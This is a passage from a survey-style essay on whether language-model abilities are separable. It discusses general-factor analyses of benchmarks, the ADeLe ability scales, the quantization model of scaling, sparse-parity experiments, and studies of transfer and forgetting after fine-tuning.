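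Some direct evidence supports mutualism in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one in which a general factor drives both abilities. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged six to eight.

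None of this shows that mutualism happens in neural networks, and a table of final scores couldn't show it, because mutualism is a claim about how abilities develop. If it does happen, abilities that strengthened each other during training could still rely on separate parts of the trained network. A network's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so removing one ability after that could leave the other intact.

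Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of the general factor. It can be a statistical regularity, where a single component summarises many scores, or a cause, a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. In Thomson's model, process overlap and mutualism, the general factor exists only in the first sense, like a consumer price index that closely tracks the price of bread but doesn't determine it.

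### Deep and contingent worlds

In AI, a general factor could also arise because companies decide what their models should be good at, a cause psychologists rarely have to consider. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, each of which takes completely separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

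Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. For example, if a company's overall effort accounts for 80% of the variance in every score and the remaining 20% is unrelated across benchmarks, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.8. The general factor then has a single cause, the company's budget and staff, but nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio,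 and its largest negative weights were on video and visual tests and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham takes this "Claudiness" as evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But Burnham calls it "not very strong evidence", and there are statistical reasons to agree. The second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, which has only positive weights, so it was bound to have some negative ones. Those negative weights don't show that training models as agents makes them worse at mathematics. Burnham also filled in missing scores from the nearest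 neighbours in the data, which might have strengthened or blurred a pattern that was already borderline.

Burnham sees better evidence for the contingent world in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as the practice environments that Patel describes, though such practice might still improve a model at everything. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark unlike anything in the training data correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks would qualify.

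Krakauer tried a different test, reasoning that if the general factor reflects a real mechanism, the same benchmarks should cluster together in every period once that factor is removed. The remaining correlations for four of six benchmark pairs kept the same sign between the period ending in March 2024 and the next one. But all four were negative, as correlations tend to be once the first component is removed. With so few models in each period, this result does little to distinguish a shared mechanism from shared training data, which Krakauer also lists as a possible cause.

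### Differences between models and structure inside them

A deeper limitation of every study of this kind is that factor analysis describes how test-takers differ from one another but does not directly show how any of them is built. For example, people in a town who run well might also tend to swim well, but after a shoulder injury, one of them could swim badly and still run well.

Two abilities could also be uncorrelated across models and still depend on the same parts in every model. Suppose that every language model has attention heads that copy names from earlier in the text, and that these heads work equally well in all models. Disabling them might damage nearly every ability a model has. But because they work equally well in every model, they can't contribute to any correlation across models between scores on different abilities.

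The ADeLe Team, who advocate a different evaluation method, point out that factor analysis misses a skill that every model lacks. This matters for the missing-skill argument because a single factor in current models' scores is no evidence against Patel's claim that none of them can learn continually after training. If a few models acquired that skill, a new factor might appear, even though the other models had not changed.

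Models can have jagged abilities even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, although the ADeLe Team think these claims are inconsistent. The claims are compatible because people usually judge jaggedness by comparing models with humans. If every model is better at medical diagnosis than at running a vending machine, that unevenness is the same for all of them, and standardising the scores removes it.

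### Adding people to the data

Including test-takers who don't share the models' unevenness can make it visible. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the Epoch Capabilities Index with results from both models and humans, grouping the humans into tiers from the average person to committees of experts.

A single axis could not describe the abilities of both people and models, because they find different things hard. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, skilled people without expertise in the subject scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. On abstract visual puzzles, most people are nearly perfect and many models do poorly. A single ranking of ability cannot place the models above ordinary people on one test and below them on the other. The researchers could keep a one-number index only by leaving out eight benchmarks that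 people find easy.

They then fitted a version with four axes, which they named based on the benchmarks most closely tied to each: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that involve taking actions), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. In data up to August 2026, the best models were above every human tier on the science axis. On fluid intelligence, they were probably above the average person but below the experts.

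The number of axes, four, is much less certain than the finding that one axis is not enough. Test-takers had scores on only 6% of the benchmarks, about six scores each. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a product line tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. But the reversal between science questions and visual puzzles is clear in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

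In the four-axis version, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its skills at once, which is closer to the weakest-link argument, but the fitting procedure did not converge. The data were sparse, so this failure is not good evidence that skills compensate for each other.

### Rating what each question requires

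Another approach is to rate how much of each ability a question requires, without comparing test-takers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and call their set of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

There are eighteen scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each level of each scale has a written description and three example questions. A story in which someone looks for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about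 quantities. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

They use the ratings to build an ability profile for each model. To measure knowledge of natural science at level 3, for example, they select the questions with a natural-science rating of 3 and no higher rating on any other scale, and calculate the share the model answers correctly. They repeat this at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which its chance of success falls to 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, scored 4.3 for natural science.

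A model's ability score does not depend on how other models perform, and it changes little if a benchmark contains more hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. A weakness that all models share, which factor analysis would miss, would show up as a low score in every profile, as long as the ability has a scale. The method can't reveal a missing skill that nobody thought to include, and its first version covers only text, with few questions that involve acting or interacting.

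The profiles of fifteen models suggest that knowledge and reasoning are partly separable. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better on the logical and quantitative scales, and at picking out relevant information, even when they were fairly small. So one kind of change to a model seems to affect some abilities more than others. But the profiles don't fully isolate each ability, because a question with a science rating of 4 may also require level-4 reasoning. A low science score can therefore partly reflect weak reasoning.

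#### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that uses a question's nineteen ratings to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. They measured the predictors' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The supplement to the *Nature* paper compares the full set of ratings with smaller sets. The figures below are averages over the fifteen models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

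| What the predictor uses | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All nineteen ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The full set of ratings predicts performance as well as a language model trained for the task, and does better on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over from one test to another. But on new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating achieves about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over chance, and six ratings do nearly as well as nineteen. Much of a question's difficulty for a model therefore seems to be general. The predictions were also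 weaker for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks they scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge o1.

The table also shows how much scores depend on things that aren't skills in the usual sense. A test that requires ten correct simple additions is harder than a test that requires one, but it takes no more mathematical ability. Low scores on long tasks can therefore come from the risk of error accumulating across steps, as with the model in the introduction that succeeded at each step 74% of the time.

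#### Whether the scales are independent

Most pairs of scales correlate weakly or moderately across the 16,108 questions. Two correlations exceed 0.8, and both involve the scale for forming concepts and abstractions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the scales are conceptually distinct, meaning that someone could write a question that requires a lot of one ability and little of another.

Questions can require different abilities without those abilities being separable in models. A question can require arithmetic and no social understanding, even if every model that improves at one also improves at the other. The oldest models in the sample scored low on nearly all the scales and the newest scored high, so the models' profiles show a strong general trend.

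The ratings do lend some support to Thomson's premise that tests overlap. One benchmark, based on civil service examinations, is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable ability on most of the other scales. If ordinary benchmarks mix abilities this way, their scores would correlate somewhat even if the abilities were unrelated.

#### Combining strengths and weaknesses

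The supplement also tests a simple rule for combining abilities. This test bears on the weakest-link argument more directly than any correlation. For each scale, the rule subtracts the level the question requires from the model's ability and converts the difference into a probability of success, then averages the probabilities across scales.

The type of average determines how much a single weakness matters. Suppose a question has two requirements, and the model is two levels above one and two levels below the other. Its chances of meeting them are 88% and 12%. An ordinary average gives a 50% chance of success, so strength compensates for weakness. A geometric average, which multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, gives 32%. A strict weakest-link rule gives the lower probability, 12%.

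Zhou and colleagues compared the ordinary average, the geometric average and an intermediate average, which would give 37% in this example. The intermediate average ranked questions best, with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.74 for each of the others. A serious shortfall in one ability therefore seems to hurt more than an equal surplus in another helps, but not to determine the outcome by itself. The differences are small, and the researchers did not report results for a rule as strict as taking the minimum.

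## Theories in which skills are learned one at a time

Test scores from finished models don't show how the models acquired their abilities, so researchers have to study training to find out. If networks learn skills one at a time, each as a self-contained unit, then skills would be separable in training regardless of how test scores correlate.

This idea became popular partly because it explains how a network's average loss can fall smoothly even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and it falls predictably as developers add parameters or data. Yet one model may fail at a task that a somewhat larger one does well. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a huge number of sudden gains.

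"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that knowledge comes in discrete units, which it calls quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network has either learned it or hasn't. The paper also assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often quanta are useful follows a power law, so a few help with a great deal of text and a very large number help only rarely.

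### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Number the quanta from the most used to the least, and let pₖ be the share of predictions that use quantum k. The power law makes pₖ proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number that depends on the data. Suppose that every prediction uses exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of

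L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …)

because every prediction costs at least a, and a prediction that uses an unlearned quantum costs b − a more. The sum in brackets is roughly proportional to the area under the curve 1/k^(α+1) from n onwards, which is proportional to 1/n^α. The avoidable part of the loss, L − a, therefore falls as n^(−α). This is a smooth curve, although each quantum arrives in a single jump.

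If α is 1, for example, the most common quantum covers 61% of predictions. After the network has learned ten quanta, 5.8% of predictions still depend on an unlearned one, and after a hundred, 0.6% do. The hundredth quantum covers only 0.006% of predictions, so learning it would not noticeably change the average.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to model size and the avoidable loss follows the same power law in model size. They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. With D training examples in total, the network can learn only the quanta that appear often enough, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

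If this model is right, a network lacks a skill because the skill was too rare in the training data, or because the network ran out of capacity before learning it. More examples or more parameters would add the skill, and the network would improve only on text that uses it. This is very close to the toolbox picture. But the derivation shows only that discrete skills could produce the curve. Gradual improvement at everything could produce it too, much as Thomson's bonds and a single general ability produce the same correlations.

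### A task made of independent skills

To test whether the mechanism works in an actual network, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few are control bits. Exactly one of them is 1, and its position indicates the subtask. The rest are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The network is trained only on strings and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

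In this small example, the task bits are the same in both rows but the subtask is different:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Values there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101100 | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 101100 | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 task bits, and their frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more subtasks, as did networks trained on larger datasets.

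These results match the theory, but the design of the task makes them likely. A predictor that uses only two of the three correct positions does no better than chance, so there is little room for gradual progress. The subtasks are also independent by construction, since only one control bit is on at a time and the positions for one subtask give no information about the positions for another.

### Why networks behave as if skills were separate

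Even when the 500 subtasks are independent, they compete for the same neurons in a single network, so it is surprising that a theory of separate skills works as well as it does. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied this in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model has a built-in function for each parity and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill k is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates a two-layer network.

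The product makes learning sudden. Each number grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other, so progress is slow while both are small, then speeds up, and levels off near the target. The solution for the strength R of skill k after training time T is

Rₖ(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpₖST))

where S is the target strength, Rₖ(0) is the strength at the start, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. If all skills start equally weak, they differ only in pₖ, their frequency. Since pₖ multiplies T, a skill that is half as common follows the same S-shaped curve at half the speed, whatever happens to the other skills.

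Nam and colleagues then compared this model with an ordinary two-layer network. They adjusted one number to fit a network trained on a single skill, then predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. Performance on each skill began to improve quickly at about the predicted time, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning it, because several neurons contributed to a skill and some of them lagged behind. Similar versions of the model predicted how much data and how many neurons the network needed: about 800 examples and four neurons per skill.

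Nam and colleagues speculate that differences in frequency keep the skills apart in the network, which lacks the solvable model's built-in separation. In their main experiment, the second skill was about a third as common as the first, and the fifth about a thirteenth as common. The parameters that matter for a common skill change much faster than those that matter for a rare one, so the network learns in stages. Little else is being learned at each stage, so the skills have little chance to interfere with each other, and the network behaves as if they were decoupled.

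This explanation is plausible for five skills but less so for thousands. Under the same power law, the hundredth skill is only 1.6% more common than the next, so the stages would have to overlap. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), a theoretical paper, derives a power law for subtasks from the structure of the data, which supports an assumption of the quantization model. But the paper's model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not strictly one after another.

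Unrelated skills can also affect each other through the training procedure. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, when it should have taken ten times as long if neither task affected the other. Rapid progress on the rare task began just after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the researchers call the domino effect.

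Their explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent adds together the changes that would reduce each task's error, and a rare task gets small changes throughout training. Many networks, including this one, are instead trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the changes. In the extreme case, every parameter moves by a fixed amount and the data determine only the direction. The common task then determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it, after which the rare task gets full-size steps. On this account, removing the common task from the data would let the network learn the rare one sooner, even though the two tasks are unrelated.

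### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that treating quanta as independent was a simplification, since some might depend on others. In their 2025 study of narrow AI, they dropped the assumption and used a new version of the task, compositional multitask sparse parity. Several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of the bits at all the positions that belong to those subtasks. No two subtasks share a position. In the small example above, control bits of 110 would make all six task bits count. Three of those six are 1s, so the answer would be 1.

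In the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used four simple subtasks with four positions each, and a composite task that combined all sixteen positions. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, even though every example was of that task rather than one in five.

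This is probably because finding a parity gets much harder as the number of positions grows. A network that has to find sixteen positions at once gets almost no feedback until it has found them all. But the parity of sixteen bits is also the parity of four smaller parities. If the network has already learned those smaller parities as simple subtasks, its first hidden layer can compute them, and the second only has to combine four values.

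Results from networks with a single hidden layer partly support this explanation. These networks have no second layer in which to combine the answers. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite from the mixed data, and they took much longer. But they still did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the simple subtasks must also help in some other way.

This is a clear case of a skill that is not separable in training. If a network failed at the composite task, training it on more examples of that task would not have helped, because it needed practice at the prerequisite skills. Michaud and colleagues warn, however, that the task is "fairly contrived" and that effects on real tasks may be weaker. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge of it is useless, whereas someone who half understands French can translate some sentences.

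Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, include prerequisites in the theory. In their version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often it is useful. In their example, computing x⁸ is hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. Learning one skill can therefore change which skill is learned next.

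One experiment used pairs of parity tasks in which the second task, the child, builds on the answer to the first, the parent. When the child appeared in training about as often as the parent, networks learned the parent first. When the child appeared five times as often, they learned most of the children first, apparently without relying on the parent. So whether one skill is a prerequisite for another may depend on the mix of training data, and there may be no fixed tree of prerequisites that applies to every network.

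Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer on only 300 numbers to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They extracted 13 candidate quanta from the record of its training and built a simpler replica, which matched 84.7% of the original's predictions. The original was worst at numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which were rare in the training data.

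They then tried to supply what was missing by writing a short program for naming numbers, turning it into a network, and using that network's intermediate steps as extra training targets for another transformer. Its accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose to 89.0%, compared with 61.7% for an identical transformer without the extra targets. The experiment shows that detailed guidance helps, but it doesn't show that one skill can be added alone. The targets covered the whole procedure, in twenty units, and accuracy rose even more on another group of difficult numbers.

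### Looking for discrete skills in language models

Unlike number naming, most of what language models learn doesn't follow a short, known procedure. In the original paper on the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues ran a first test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. They measured the models' loss on about ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most, it fell at several sizes.

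They suggest that most predictions use several quanta, and call these predictions "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. They say discreteness is probably their "riskiest assumption" and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would change the parameters in similar ways. Many of the 400 groups made sense to a human reader, such as one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory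 but not strong support for it.

Researchers have since used the quantization model more often than they have tested it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula from it for training with limited data, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive architecture might improve faster with scale. Even if such formulas fit well, they don't show that skills are discrete, for the same reason that a smooth loss curve doesn't.

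More direct evidence comes from Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025). In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, they split the average loss by individual example and by the direction in which the parameters were moving. They first tried this on a small transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, sums that required carrying a digit made up at most about half of any group. When they also split the loss by direction, they found a group that was 97% carries.

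They then applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Again, groups of examples improved together, often abruptly, while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Many of these groups corresponded to a point of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This suggests that some gradual curves hide sudden gains. However, their formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when improvement speeds up most. Every curve has such a moment, so the formula can't establish that the gain was sudden.

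Some of the groups were also linked. Changing the parameters along one direction had opposite effects on the loss for noun phrases that rename something ("Paris, the capital") and for similar-looking phrases in lists. One would not expect this of independent units.

#### Sudden, but at random times

A sharp improvement between two model sizes might also be luck, since training starts from random values. Michaud and colleagues had raised this possibility for their own results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, models that differ only in their starting values either succeed or fail, with few in between. As models get larger, the distribution of outcomes shifts continuously. Someone who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success changed gradually.

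*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. In one test, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and had to predict the next 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for most of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all models with at least 160 million parameters did.

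Each jump coincided with a change in the attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of sixteen heads from just after a jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the new ability. Using fewer heads recovered less, and the counting task needed at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. So an ability can appear all at once and still be spread over many parts of the network.

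These are the best examples so far of all-or-nothing learning in real language models, but they concern narrow abilities. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested a single prompt for each task, because the model learned different prompts for the same task at slightly different times. An ability as broad as mathematics could consist of many such jumps and still improve gradually overall. The random timing also counts against the quantization model, in which frequency alone determines the order of learning.

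#### Whether all models learn in the same order

Over a wider range of tasks, models learn in a fairly regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks during training. The rank correlation between the orders of two models averaged 0.81. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Multistep arithmetic was among the last.

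This shared order does not show that the skills are discrete. Models that improved gradually at everything would also all pass 80% on easy tasks before hard ones. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how soon each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the agreement between models dropped substantially. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still being bad at the task. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how much of the shared order reflects learning rather than task difficulty.

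They also built composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than either of its components. Again, this would often happen even if learning the composite didn't depend on learning the components. If errors are independent, success rates multiply along a chain, as in the ten-step job, so a model will reach a fixed threshold later on the composite than on its components. The other 22 cases show that a component, at least as people define and test it, is not always a prerequisite. Models learned the composite before one of its components in 19 of them and before both in three.

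Finally, Liu and colleagues tried to use tasks that produced similar activity inside a model to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were good when based on other composite tasks, but the average error rose for every model when only simple tasks were used. This may just be because composite tasks are harder. But it could also mean that chaining steps together is a separate ability, in which case a model could have every component skill and still fail at the combination.

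## What training on one ability does to the others

A developer who wants a better coding assistant usually starts with a language model that can already translate, summarise and answer questions, then gives it extra training in coding. The model's other abilities may improve, which researchers call transfer, get worse, which they call interference, or stay the same. Coding is separable in training only if its training leaves the other abilities unchanged.

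To find out which of these happens, researchers test a model on many benchmarks, train it on problems from a single domain, and repeat the tests. Most use one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

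### Training on mathematics alone

Language models improved very quickly at mathematics in 2025. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this made them better at anything else. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on long solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Another learned by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with only the final answers as a guide. The table shows scores in per cent on six of the twelve benchmarks.

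| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

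Both copies became much better at competition mathematics. The supervised copy also improved at science, but it got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions. The reinforcement learning copy improved on all twelve benchmarks, though by less than one point on IFEval.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks, they divide every gain by the score before training and take the average, ΔR. The index for other kinds of reasoning is then

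TI = 100 × ΔR(other reasoning) / ΔR(mathematics)

and they calculate a second index for tasks that need little reasoning. The reinforcement learning copy scored 79.6 and 29.3, and the supervised copy scored 68.6 and −41.2.

The index can mislead because it divides by numbers that may be very small. About seven-eighths of the reinforcement learning copy's relative gain in other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, on which the original model scored only 10.7%. Another supervised copy, which learned from solutions without long chains of thought, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest in the experiment, because the divisor was its very slight gain in mathematics. The individual scores are more reliable, and they support the main finding.

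The supervised copy's lower scores may not all reflect lost abilities. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, its choice of words departed from the original model's at 158 points, often with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively", while the reinforcement learning copy's departed at only 14. The supervised copy had apparently learned to check its work at length, as Qwen3-32B does, and did so even where it did not help, which may have lowered some of its scores.

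### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then trains only on a second may lose its ability to do the first almost entirely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes whichever parameters reduce the error on the current examples, including parameters that the first task depends on.

If a network forgets an old task while training on a new one, that doesn't show that the two abilities are incompatible or that the network lacks the capacity for both. Suppose the old task requires two parameters to add up to 10, and both are 5. The new task requires the first to be 8 and doesn't depend on the second. Training on the new task moves the first parameter to 8 and leaves the second at 5, so the sum is 13 and the old task fails. The values 8 and 2 would have satisfied both tasks, and training on a mixture of old and new examples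 could have found them.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both reach the same performance on the new task. They found this for language models and for models that control robots. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model gives.

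For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other half. An ideal form of reinforcement learning would eliminate the wrong answers and keep the two methods in proportion, at 60% and 40%. Each correct answer would become twice as likely, so the divergence from the original model would be ln 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on a textbook that always uses method B would make those answers five times as likely, for a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61. Both models would always solve the problem, but the second would have changed more than it needed to.

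The measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. On IFEval prompts, which are unrelated to mathematics, the divergence was 0.283 for the supervised copy without long chains of thought and 0.019 for the reinforcement learning copy. The smaller divergence helps explain why reinforcement learning does less damage, but not why practice in mathematics would improve anything else.

### Transfer between domains

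In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller set of comparisons using reinforcement learning. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The logic problems involved working out who is lying, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
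|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice in logic improved mathematics almost as much as practice in mathematics did. But on the logic test, copies that practised other domains reached at most 33%, while the copy that practised logic reached 98%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, the initial training on general text, so almost any practice could activate that knowledge. Logic problems and puzzles were probably rarer in that text, so the model had to learn them directly.

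The science test offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, probably because it failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. The gain could mean only that the model had learned to finish its answers in the expected form, so "activate" may describe quite a modest change.

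*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) studies models that look for counterexamples to mathematical statements. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 13% to 65%, although the training included no problems from it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 83% to 88%, and supervised training alone left it at 82%. The smaller GSM8K gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, because the original model already formatted its answers correctly on that benchmark.

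Some transfer is harder to explain as formatting. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. The share of olympiad-level mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Supervised training contributed seven of the 20 percentage points, so it can also produce transfer.

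Transfer is often strongest between tasks with a similar structure. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at haggling in one simulated market raised a model's score in another from 0.17 to 0.49, the largest gain between any two of six negotiation games. Transfer also occurs between tasks that look different. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its predictions improved by 14 points for terminals, 12 for web search and 5 for calls to external tools. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments react to actions. Since the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, the model may already have had most of that knowledge.

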